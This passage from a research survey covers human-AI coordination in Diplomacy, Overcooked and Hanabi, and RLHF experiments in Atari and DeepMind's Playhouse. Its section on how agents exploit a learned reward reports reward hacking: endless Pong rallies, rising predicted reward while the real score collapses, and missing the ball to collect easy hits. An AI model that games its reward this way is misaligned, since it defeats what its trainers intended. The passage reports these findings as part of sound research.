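Jacob and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. One limits how far the agent can move from the clone. With any number of players, the long-run KL divergence of the final policy from the clone is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible scores. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so a λ of 0.1 gives a limit of 10. This limit is very loose, because an agent could stay within it while always choosing an action that the clone plays once in 22,000 times.

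The other theorem concerns strength, and it covers only two-player zero-sum games. If both players use the same λ, their policies approach a point where neither can gain more than

λ · log(1/τ_min)

by switching to another policy. Here τ_min is the smallest probability the clone gives to any available action. If that is one in a thousand, the possible gain is at most 0.007 when λ is 0.001, but 0.69 when λ is 0.1. A small λ therefore guarantees nearly optimal play and a large one guarantees little. Neither theorem says how well the agent will score with six other players or how accurately it will predict people, so both have to be tested.

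### Results at different values of λ

Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy on 226 recorded games. To measure strength, they had one agent play 700 games against six copies of the clone. The scores in the table have standard errors of 1.4 to 1.7 points.

| λ | Average score among six clones |
|---|---|
| Very large (another copy of the clone) | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
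| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0 (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% |

At a λ of 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did, for both weak and strong players, and according to Jacob and colleagues it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone. Its cross-entropy also matched the clone's, so the result does not depend on looking only at the most probable order. Search had improved on the clone's accuracy in chess and Go, but it did not clearly do so in Diplomacy.

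With λ set to 0.001, the agent's accuracy was about 6% higher than ordinary hedge's, and its score was 6.2 points higher, which is roughly two and a half times the standard error of the difference. The best value of λ is less certain, because the difference between the scores at 0.001 and 0.0001 is within the margin of error.

The penalty on departing from human play probably helps here, rather than lowering scores as might be expected, because the search applies it to all seven simulated players. With this anchor, the search models opponents who choose somewhat as people do. That is much closer to how six clones behave than the model in ordinary hedge, where opponents are also looking for an equilibrium.

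The test was also a favourable one, because the opponents were copies of the clone that served as the anchor. Against a mixed pool of agents, the version with a λ of 0.001 scored 32.9%, only slightly more than the 31.3% for a similar search without a penalty. The clone scored 7.9%.

### Modelling other players with a range of λ values

A single λ is limiting because people differ in how carefully they play and because, as the two-convention game showed, the best way to play with them is not necessarily to play as they do. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues addressed both problems with DiL-piKL, which replaces the single λ with a distribution. In each round of the search, each simulated player draws a λ at random from this distribution and updates its policy accordingly. The agent therefore prepares for a mixture of players, some that play much like the human clone and others that play mainly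 to score.

For most of the game, the possible values of λ are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each equally likely, and the agent itself plays with the lowest. On the first turn, the possible values are higher and the agent plays with a λ of 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

The researchers also used DiL-piKL throughout self-play, and called the resulting agents Diplodocus. The agents started from a clone trained on about 46,000 online games, but only on the orders of players in the top half of the ratings. This clone remained the anchor throughout training. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Both used the same search settings when they played, so they differed only in training.

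A simpler approach is to assume that every other player acts like the clone and learn the best response. The researchers trained an agent called BRBot this way. The clone blunders more often than people do, so BRBot can learn to count on mistakes that people rarely make. Some positions can be held only with exact orders, which the clone often fails to find, so it also gives a misleading picture of those positions.

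Self-play was essential to the improvement. DiL-piKL did little better than ordinary hedge when combined with networks trained only on human games, but it did much better with networks trained through self-play using DiL-piKL.

In games against a pool of other agents, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. HumanDNVI-NPU scored 20%, BRBot 18%, DNVI 15% and DORA 13%, all with standard errors of one point. The pool may have favoured Diplodocus, because five of its eight standard members also used DiL-piKL.

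Diplodocus-High also remained good at predicting human orders throughout training, while its score against human-like agents rose. But this accuracy was measured on the network that proposes actions, before search. That network learned to predict players with a λ of 0.01 or 0.1, whereas the agent chose its own orders with a λ of 0.0001 after the first turn. The result is good evidence that Diplodocus-High kept a realistic model of people, but weaker evidence that its own moves were human-like.

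### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, recruited through Diplomacy mailing lists and a popular website for the game. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour, so that nobody would earn more by colluding.

Four agents played 50 games each. The table shows the top six of the 43 participants with at least five games, along with DORA. The margins are standard errors.

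| Participant | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Person | 4 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| Person | 5 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The Elo ratings correct for the strength of the opposition and for the country each participant played, since some countries have better starting positions. Two people had higher average scores than either Diplodocus agent, but the one who averaged 35% had played only two games, and the one who averaged 29% had played only one.

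Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be luck. DORA's 13% was about average for this group, a modest result for a program that had beaten top players at the two-player version.

The lead over BRBot is four points, with a standard error of nearly six. If the true difference were four points, each agent would have had to play about 400 games, eight times as many as it did, for the lead to reach twice its standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. They conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this group.

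The contractor running the games also ended roughly the first 80 too early. To keep games short, each was supposed to end at random, with a 20% chance at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912 and 40% from 1913. The agents had trained for these ending times, and the players expected them. The early endings could also have distorted the comparison between agents if some played more of the affected games than others.

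DORA, which was trained by self-play without human data, predicted human orders in the recorded games badly and scored much lower than Diplodocus in the tournament with people. The two tests have different weaknesses, since recorded players cannot react to an agent, while a tournament has few games and a lot of luck. Together they are strong evidence that this training produced the wrong conventions for playing with people.

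The tournament results don't show how much of Diplodocus's success came from its KL penalty. BRBot used human data without keeping its play close to the behavioral clone, and its results were not distinguishable from Diplodocus's. The evidence that Diplodocus is better comes mainly from games between agents. Neither DNVI nor HumanDNVI-NPU took part, so the tournament also did not test whether an agent that only starts from human play would do badly with people.

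### Three experts' opinions

Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent had played in which. Each expert saw seven games by each agent, one as each country, and no two experts saw the same games. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-High as the most human-like, and one chose Diplodocus-Low.

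The experts disagreed sharply about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low's overall strength "exceptional" and another "very weak". One found Diplodocus-High poor at cooperating, while another thought it worked well with people. With only seven games per agent, the experts may have seen an agent at its best or worst. They were also comparing agents with one another, so their answers do not show whether they could have told Diplodocus from a person.

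Their criticisms of the other two agents were more consistent and fit the idea that conventions matter. DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and misjudged how people would respond. One expert noticed that it did not allow for vindictiveness, and seemed to play as if a neighbour would stop attacking when that was the better move. BRBot signalled constantly, but its signals often made no sense. It offered support to every other player, which one expert considered no better than signalling to nobody. It also sometimes supported moves that would have made it lose its own centres.

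The expert who found Diplodocus-High uncooperative described it as "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". The expert wrote that many strong no-press players are similarly self-reliant, but that this style would not work in games where players can talk. Meta's later agent Cicero was built to play that version.

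## Laboratory games with human partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

In Diplomacy every ally is also a rival, so an agent can do badly with people by trusting the wrong player or by using the wrong conventions. Fully cooperative games remove this rivalry because all players share one score, and researchers can measure how far that score falls when an agent plays with a person instead of the partners it trained with.

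### The two games and the cross-play test

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. In the simplified version that researchers use, two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The kitchen layouts make this difficult. In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a narrow loop and block each other unless they go around it in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach only the ingredients and dishes, and the other only the pots and the serving counter.

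In Hanabi, two to five players hold cards that only their partners can see. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in them, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a few hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

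Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so good teams agree on what a hint implies beyond its literal meaning. Agents trained by self-play develop their own conventions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a person would not guess.

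Researchers can detect such private conventions with a cross-play test. They train several agents separately, with the same method but different random starting points, and then pair them. If each agent scores well with a copy of itself but badly with the others, the training has produced arbitrary conventions. The test of separately trained DORA agents in Diplomacy worked this way. Cross-play needs no human players, but a good result shows only that the agents agree with one another, perhaps on a convention that people never use.

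### Training with a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test whether self-play's success in competitive games carries over to teamwork. They expected it would not, because an agent that plays as if its partner will respond perfectly can do very badly when a person plays something weaker. In their example, one option gives the team a reward of 8 if the person responds perfectly and only 1 otherwise.

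Researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens and trained two clones on separate halves of the recordings. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human during testing. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new agent to score well alongside the first clone, much as BRBot learned to play against cloned opponents in Diplomacy. In most kitchens, the agent began with self-play, and the clone gradually replaced the agent's copy as its partner. Without this first stage, the agent tended to let a competent clone do all the work.

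The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but struggled to match even a plain clone's score when paired with the proxy. The agent trained with a cloned partner did much better with the proxy, although it fell short of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, and each person played with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and than agents trained in a population of three (p < 0.01). Its score was clearly higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the others in two. In some kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than pairs of people did.

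The result depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers left out 41 recordings, many of them of people who ignored the task and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Much of the self-play agents' trouble came from their habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for a soup there while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they expected traffic to flow one way and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. The agent trained with the clone used both pots, and when it carried onions, it usually adapted to the route the person chose.

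The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents, for instance by staying off the only route an agent would take. The proxy could not learn during a game, so testing with a proxy can make an inflexible agent look worse than it would be with people.

The experiment also did not establish why the clone helped. A clone acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have helped by exposing its partner to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because agents trained in a population had failed in similar ways, but that population was very small.

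### Training partners without human data

If variety is what matters, a developer could train agents without recordings of people. An early method of this kind was other-play, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu and colleagues, 2020). It targets conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options.

In the usual example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine and scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. Two agents trained separately will choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-play shuffles the nine equivalent levers for the agent's partner during training, so the agent can reliably match its partner only by choosing the tenth, which earns 0.9.

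In Hanabi, the equivalent options are the colours. After they are shuffled, a "red" hint can no longer mean "play your newest card", but a hint of any colour still can. The developer has to specify which options are equivalent, and two groups of agents may still choose differently between options that aren't equivalent. Agents also can't learn from the rules which convention people have adopted, as in the earlier game where 90% of people choose A.

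Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, obtained variety more directly with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. Agents from separate runs follow different conventions, and the earlier versions are less skilled. A new agent then learned to score well with all 96 versions. These partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

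Training the agent with unskilled partners as well as fully trained ones more than doubled its average deliveries per game with a human proxy, from 4.7 to 10.6. With a partner that acted at random, the average rose from 1.0 to 8.6. The number of training partners mattered less, as increasing the self-play runs from four to 128 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.8.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained alongside a clone (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, although their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

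This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. But the clone-trained agent had only one training partner, cloned from half of just 25 recorded games, while the other agent had 96 partners. The study shows that training with many artificial partners can be better than training with one crude model of a person, but it leaves open whether human data would still help once the partners are varied. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human data with varied partners.

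In kitchens with two pots, the new fictitious co-play agent divided its use between them about as evenly as people did. On a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (one pot only), people averaged 0.14 and the agent 0.11, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. An agent can acquire a human-like habit without human data if the habit is also a flexible way to play.

Training with artificial partners cannot expose an agent to a preference that none of them has. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. When a person tried to make tomato soup, a fictitious co-play agent added onions, producing worthless mixed soups.

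Other studies have found an advantage for varied training. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in Coordination Ring with four agents. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The people followed several different conventions, so an agent that had learned only the most popular one would have failed with some people. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people compared a self-play agent with one trained to be more robust. In all but one kitchen, the robust agent scored higher and more people preferred it.

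A rigid agent can still be a good partner. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), which analysed data from 130 participants, describes an agent that always moved anticlockwise. People noticed this and easily adapted to it. In the simplest kitchen, four training methods gave similarly high scores.

### Guessing what kind of partner this is

A more recent approach has the agent identify its partner's strategy during the game. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained a network on games between artificial agents and sorted the strategies it found into types. They then trained an agent to respond to each type. In play, the agent keeps a weight for every type. After each of the partner's actions, it updates the weights in two steps:

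1. It multiplies each weight by the probability that this type would have taken the action, raised to a power that sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
2. It takes a small fraction α of the total and shares it equally among the types.

The second step stops any weight from falling below α divided by the number of types. Without it, a long run of consistent behaviour would reduce the other types' weights almost to zero, and the agent would be very slow to detect a change in the partner's plan. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through simulated games, an agent without this step kept responding as if the first partner were still playing.

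In the study, 119 participants recruited online each played a four-minute round with each of three agents. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two agents, neither of which used human data. Participants also rated the new agent higher for fluency and trust than the simpler of the other two, which had learned one general response to a population.

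In simulation, that simpler agent did much better in Forced Coordination, averaging 70 points compared with 28. The researchers suggest that adapting helps little when roles are strict. None of the three agents had trained with a human clone, so we can't tell from the study whether human data would have improved the best one.

### When people's liking and their scores disagree

In Overcooked, people often, but not always, prefer the partners they score higher with. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people made about as many deliveries with the clone-trained agent as with agents trained together in a population, but they preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). Some participants complained of partners that got stuck until the person moved out of their way, a problem that may not show up in the number of deliveries.

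In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues paired people with an agent trained with other-play and with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The teams' scores were similar, but people liked the learned agent less, so the scores alone did not show how people felt about their partners.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) followed this up with 241 people, who did not know which agents they were playing with. This time, they rated SmartBot and a version of other-play about equally for teamwork. Agents trained by off-belief learning, a method explained below, were among the best rated, so a learned agent can be more popular than a rule-based one. The study also found evidence against the common assumption that people prefer agents with higher cross-play scores.

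A project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory distinguished playing like a person from playing well with one. *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (Kantack, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Hanabi agent that scores each action using weights for 12 considerations, such as the chance that a card is playable. The researchers first set the weights to match how players described their own strategy. The agent predicted people's decisions accurately only after large changes to these weights, which suggests that the players did not know their own priorities well.

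After fitting, the agent agreed with 64.2% of 376 decisions by one player. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored much worse than the version tuned for self-play did. The developers then tuned a third version to complement the human-like one. This version strongly avoided hints that single out an unplayable card, which the human-like version had neither favored nor avoided. In tests with a pool of 21 people, the laboratory's agent outscored three others, including two that often achieve perfect scores in self-play.

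### Search with a human anchor in Hanabi

The team that developed piKL-hedge for Diplomacy also tested regularised search in Hanabi. They trained a clone to imitate play in about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. For each decision, the search samples hands the player might hold, tries each legal action, and plays out the rest of the game assuming everyone follows the clone. The agent then combines each action's average final score with the clone's probabilities, using the choice rule derived earlier.

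The table shows how often the search matched recorded human moves, and the average score when two agents using the search played together, sampling actions from their policies.

| λ | Human moves matched | Average score together |
|---|---|---|
| No search (the clone) | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 10 | about the same as the clone | 15.2 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 20.2 |

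These values of λ look large because Hanabi scores run up to 25. With a λ of 10, an action worth one extra point becomes only about 11% more likely relative to its alternatives, while an action that avoids losing a 20-point game becomes more than seven times as likely. The search therefore mostly preserves the clone's style while removing its disastrous mistakes, as the team saw when they reviewed the games.

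Much of the clone's weakness came from sometimes sampling unlikely actions. When it always took its most probable action, its average score rose from 8.8 to 19.7, and adding search with a λ of 10 raised it to 22.0. Removing the penalty gave a lower score than a λ of 0.5. Each agent's search assumes that its partner will play like the clone, and the penalty keeps that assumption nearly true. All these scores come from agents playing with copies of themselves, so the experiment shows that search can correct a clone's blunders without losing accuracy, but it doesn't measure how well the resulting agent would play with a person.

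### Clone people, then practise with a penalty

Search at every move is expensive. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, put the same idea into training in order to build human proxies that other researchers could test against. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a site whose players follow the H-Group conventions, a published set of strategies. They cloned the players, then trained the clone further by self-play to minimise

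(1 − λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · KL(clone ‖ agent)

with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. This λ is a share of the total, so it can't be compared with the values in the table above. The KL divergence runs in the same direction as in tree search.

| Proxy | Average score with its copy | Gain over the clone | Clone's games that scored zero | Proxy's games that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 22.6 | 3.0 | 11.4% | 0.1% |
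| Two players, second | 23.0 | 4.0 | 17.7% | under 0.1% |
| Three players, first | 20.9 | 15.7 | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| Three players, second | 21.2 | 13.9 | 66.0% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the last two columns. The first three-player clone averaged about 5.2 points overall. In the quarter of its games that did not end in zero, it averaged about 21.4, slightly more than its proxy's average. Those games may have had easier deals, but the pattern suggests self-play mainly taught the agents to avoid losing all their lives, as search did in the earlier experiment.

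Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether human conventions had survived. They paired the proxies with the original clones. A three-player clone averaged 7.2 with its own copies and 18.9 with two proxies. For comparison, they trained an agent from the same clone with no penalty, and it averaged only 6.9 with two proxies. The unpenalised agent also averaged only 4.0 with its own copies, a collapse that did not happen under other training settings, so its low scores were not entirely due to differences in conventions.

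They also compared the proxies with recorded human play. In the two-player recordings, players with a token available hinted on 47% of turns, compared with 45% and 48% for the two proxies. The amount that players knew about a card when they played it was also nearly identical. But with two players, move-matching accuracy fell from 67% for the clones to 63% for the proxies, and cross-entropy rose from 0.48 to 0.54. With three players, accuracy fell from 51% to 44% and cross-entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.62.

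The pairing test shows that the proxy's conventions are still compatible with the clone's. It can't reveal a human convention that the clone never learned, because the proxy started from that clone. The two averages are also weak evidence, since players with quite different conventions could hint equally often. The proxy is much more reliable than the clone, but its lower accuracy suggests that it has drifted modestly away from human play.

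### How other agents fare with the proxies

The challenge gives entrants only a small set of human games, including 1,858 two-player games. It scores their agents over 1,000 games with the proxies and also measures how well the agents predict recorded human moves.

| Two-player agent | Average score with proxies | Cross-entropy with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | 1.33 |
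| Trained with a clone as partner | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Clone, then self-play with a penalty | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Clone alone | 2.1 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted people best of these agents but was by far the worst partner, while the agent trained with a clone was a good partner despite predicting people poorly. When the same training method used the full set of human games, its agent scored 22.6 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies score with one another, but still predicted people poorly, with a cross-entropy of 5.00. These results fit the theory that the best response to human play need not resemble it.

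Fictitious co-play did far less well in Hanabi than in Overcooked, probably because its 36 training runs covered only a small part of the conventions possible in Hanabi. The penalised self-play agent was also weak, although the same method had produced the proxies. Its anchor had learned from so few games that staying close to it helped little.

Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, got the highest score. It trains agents in levels. A level 1 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns to rely only on their literal content. Each later level assumes that past actions came from the level below. Conventions build up from the same starting point in every run, which leaves less room for arbitrary choices. Some of these conventions match human ones, and explaining why requires a closer look at individual conventions.

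### Rare conventions that a clone can lose

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) provides a measure of conventions in Hanabi called the convention gap. An observer who knows only the cards in view and the literal meaning of the hints a player has received can calculate the exact probability that each play will fail. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate, in percentage points. A large positive gap means that players knew more than this observer, but it can also arise without any agreement between them, for instance if partners tend to hint at playable cards.

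People had an average gap of 26.2 points. For off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. About three quarters of the level 5 gap came from the habit of playing a card immediately after a colour hint pointed it out. People have the same habit, with almost the same gap (40.9 points, against 40.3 for level 5 agents). This shared habit may explain much of the method's success with the human proxies.

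People also use a convention, called the finesse on hanab.live, that the agents barely use. In a finesse, a hint about one card is a signal to play a different card, from an agreed place in the hand. When people played a card that had received no hints immediately after a colour hint about another card, the observer expected 69.6% of the plays to fail, but only 5.7% did.

Fukushima and Puphal also measured the gap for the small clone from the first section, which had learned from the challenge's open games. The most common shared convention was to play the newest card immediately after a colour hint pointed it out. The clone's gap on this convention was 59.9 points, close to level 5's 56.8. The results for rarer situations were very different.

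| Card played | People | Level 5 agent | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
| Right after a rank hint about a different card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hints about it | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |

The clone's −5.7 has a wide margin of error (−21.6 to +12.9), but even the top of that range is far below the human figure. To check the method, the researchers cloned the level 5 agent using a similar amount of data, and that clone kept most of the agent's pattern. They conclude that a clone loses conventions that are rare in its data, even when those conventions help players a lot.

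Part of the difference could be due to the clone's partner rather than to anything the clone had forgotten. The clone scored zero in every game with its own copy, so the researchers paired it with a level 5 agent. That agent seldom responds to indirect hints and probably does not use its own hints that way. A person who trusted the finesse would also have failed with such a partner, whereas the human figure of +61.3 comes from games between people who shared the convention. A fairer test would have given the clone hints from recorded human games and checked which card it played.

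Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games. In the open two-player games, colour hints about a different card preceded about 1.1% of plays. At that rate, the small clone had roughly 400 examples to learn from, and the two-player proxies may have had about 25,000. More data helped the clones of the level 5 agent, raising the correlation between their pattern of gaps and the original's from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. The proxies might have learned the finesse well, but the penalty used in their self-play could have preserved it only if their underlying clones had learned it first.

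### What a good score with a proxy can establish

A missing convention may barely affect the score. In games between level 5 agents, Fukushima and Puphal blocked plays belonging to one frequent convention, which made up 12.6% of all plays. The score fell by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 when they blocked equally many plays at random. The agents made up for the lost convention with others. Blocking eight conventions at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the losses from blocking each one separately. Two agents could therefore score almost the same with a proxy even if only one of them had learned a particular human convention.

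The human proxies also represent a particular group of players. The hanab.live players averaged 23.1 points in the two-player games used to build the proxies, while the Board Game Arena players averaged 15.9. The first average is somewhat inflated because that collection contains no games that scored zero. Even so, an agent that plays well with people who have studied the H-Group conventions may confuse a casual player. A good score with the challenge's proxies is evidence that an agent is compatible with the common habits of one skilled community.

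Researchers can check directly whether a proxy at least ranks agents in the right order. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues found that fictitious co-play ranked first, the clone-trained agent second and self-play third, both with their proxy and with people. The order is less certain in Hanabi because the game depends much more on shared conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between people and their proxies to future work.

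## Experiments that train agents on human preferences

In the Overcooked studies, people rated their partners after training had ended, so the ratings did not affect how the agents played. RLHF uses such ratings to train agents, but in most game experiments people have judged the agents on success rather than human-likeness.

### Learning Atari games from short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied RLHF to neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played seven Atari games. The agents started from random behaviour and trained without recordings of human play or access to the score. Contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, typically taking three to five seconds per pair.

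The instructions told the contractors to play the game themselves for five minutes, then choose the clip in which "better things happen". For Pong, the instructions counted knocking the ball past the opponent as good and missing it as bad. They did not favour human-like play.

With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents clearly improved in most games but often scored lower than agents trained directly on the score. The driving game Enduro was an exception because an agent trained on the score rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it has little to learn from. The contractors, however, tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

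Christiano and colleagues also used about 1,300 of their own comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, and another 900 to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Preference training can therefore produce behaviour that nobody has demonstrated and that few players would choose.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations to preference-based training in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. An expert game tester recorded a few games of each of nine Atari titles. The agent first learned to imitate the tester, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. In most of the experiments, a program that had access to the true score made the comparisons.

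Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where players must explore for a long time before scoring. Agents trained on both comparisons and recordings beat plain imitation in seven of the nine games and outscored the tester in two, Pong and Enduro. In Pong, the tester lost by eight points on average, while the agent won by 19. In Enduro, the agent scored about 1,200 and the tester 641.

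Ibarz and colleagues kept imitation in the objective throughout training. When they tried phasing it out, the agent improved in Enduro, where the tester had played poorly, but got worse in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. AlphaStar also gained most from human data when the data were still used after the initial cloning.

### How agents exploit a learned reward

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour similar to the clips it learned from, but reinforcement learning soon leads the agent to behave in ways those clips don't show. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely, because the reward model had captured only part of the game's aim.

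Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, annotators could mark down behaviour that exploited the reward model as soon as it became common, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation.

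Human judges also caused problems by trying to be helpful. They favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

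The last case shows why short comparisons can mislead. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for each hit and 2 for winning a point. Winning the point after three hits earns 5, while a 20-hit rally earns 20. The judges may never have seen a rally that long, because their clips last less than two seconds. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip with a reward of 10 loses to one with 11 just as it loses to one with 100, so the model must infer the size of the difference from other pairs.

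The human judges also mislabeled 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent stuck in an endless rally does not look much like a person, but both studies measured scores rather than how human-like the play was.

### DeepMind's Playhouse

The Playhouse is a simulated house where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, carries them out or answers. Hand-written rewards work poorly for these tasks. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of a request to put a ball close to a box. Putting the ball inside the box might technically be closest, but the speaker probably wanted it beside the box.

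Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a solver in five steps:

1. They cloned human behaviour from recordings of pairs of people playing together.
2. They recorded people giving instructions to the clone. In some sessions, a second person watched and took over when the clone was failing.
3. Raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. They made about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 sessions.
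4. The researchers trained a reward model on the marks.
5. They used reinforcement learning to train the clone to score well on the reward model.

For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", raters were supposed to give positive marks when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom or put the duck on the shelf, and negative marks when it picked up something else, wandered into another room or knocked things over. People do some of these things too, so the negative marks discouraged some human habits as well as the clone's errors.

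Raters would have found it hard to compare two sessions with different rooms and tasks, so the reward model compares moments within one session. It gives a value U(t) to everything that has happened up to time t. If raters made only positive marks between an earlier time s and a later time t, the model treats the later moment as preferred. If they made only negative marks, it treats the earlier one as preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

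P(t preferred to s) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(s) − U(t)))

During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in U. If picking up the duck raises U from 3 to 5, the reward is 2, and if dropping it then lowers U to 4, the reward is −1.

In the last step, the researchers replayed setters' recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. A recorded setter can't answer the agent's questions, so this method is poorly suited to teaching conversation. The agent also continued to train on human recordings, which kept its behaviour close to that of humans. The researchers applied a KL penalty only to the part of the policy that decides when to speak.

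In live five-minute sessions, people judged the final agent successful 89% of the time, about 92% of the human solvers' rate. The clone did significantly worse, but the paper shows its live success rate only in a chart. In an earlier test, DeepMind (2021) found that a clone of the same design succeeded just over 70% of the time, or 75% of the human rate. The tests may have differed in difficulty, so the increase from 75% to 92% of the human rate is only a rough guide to what preference training added.

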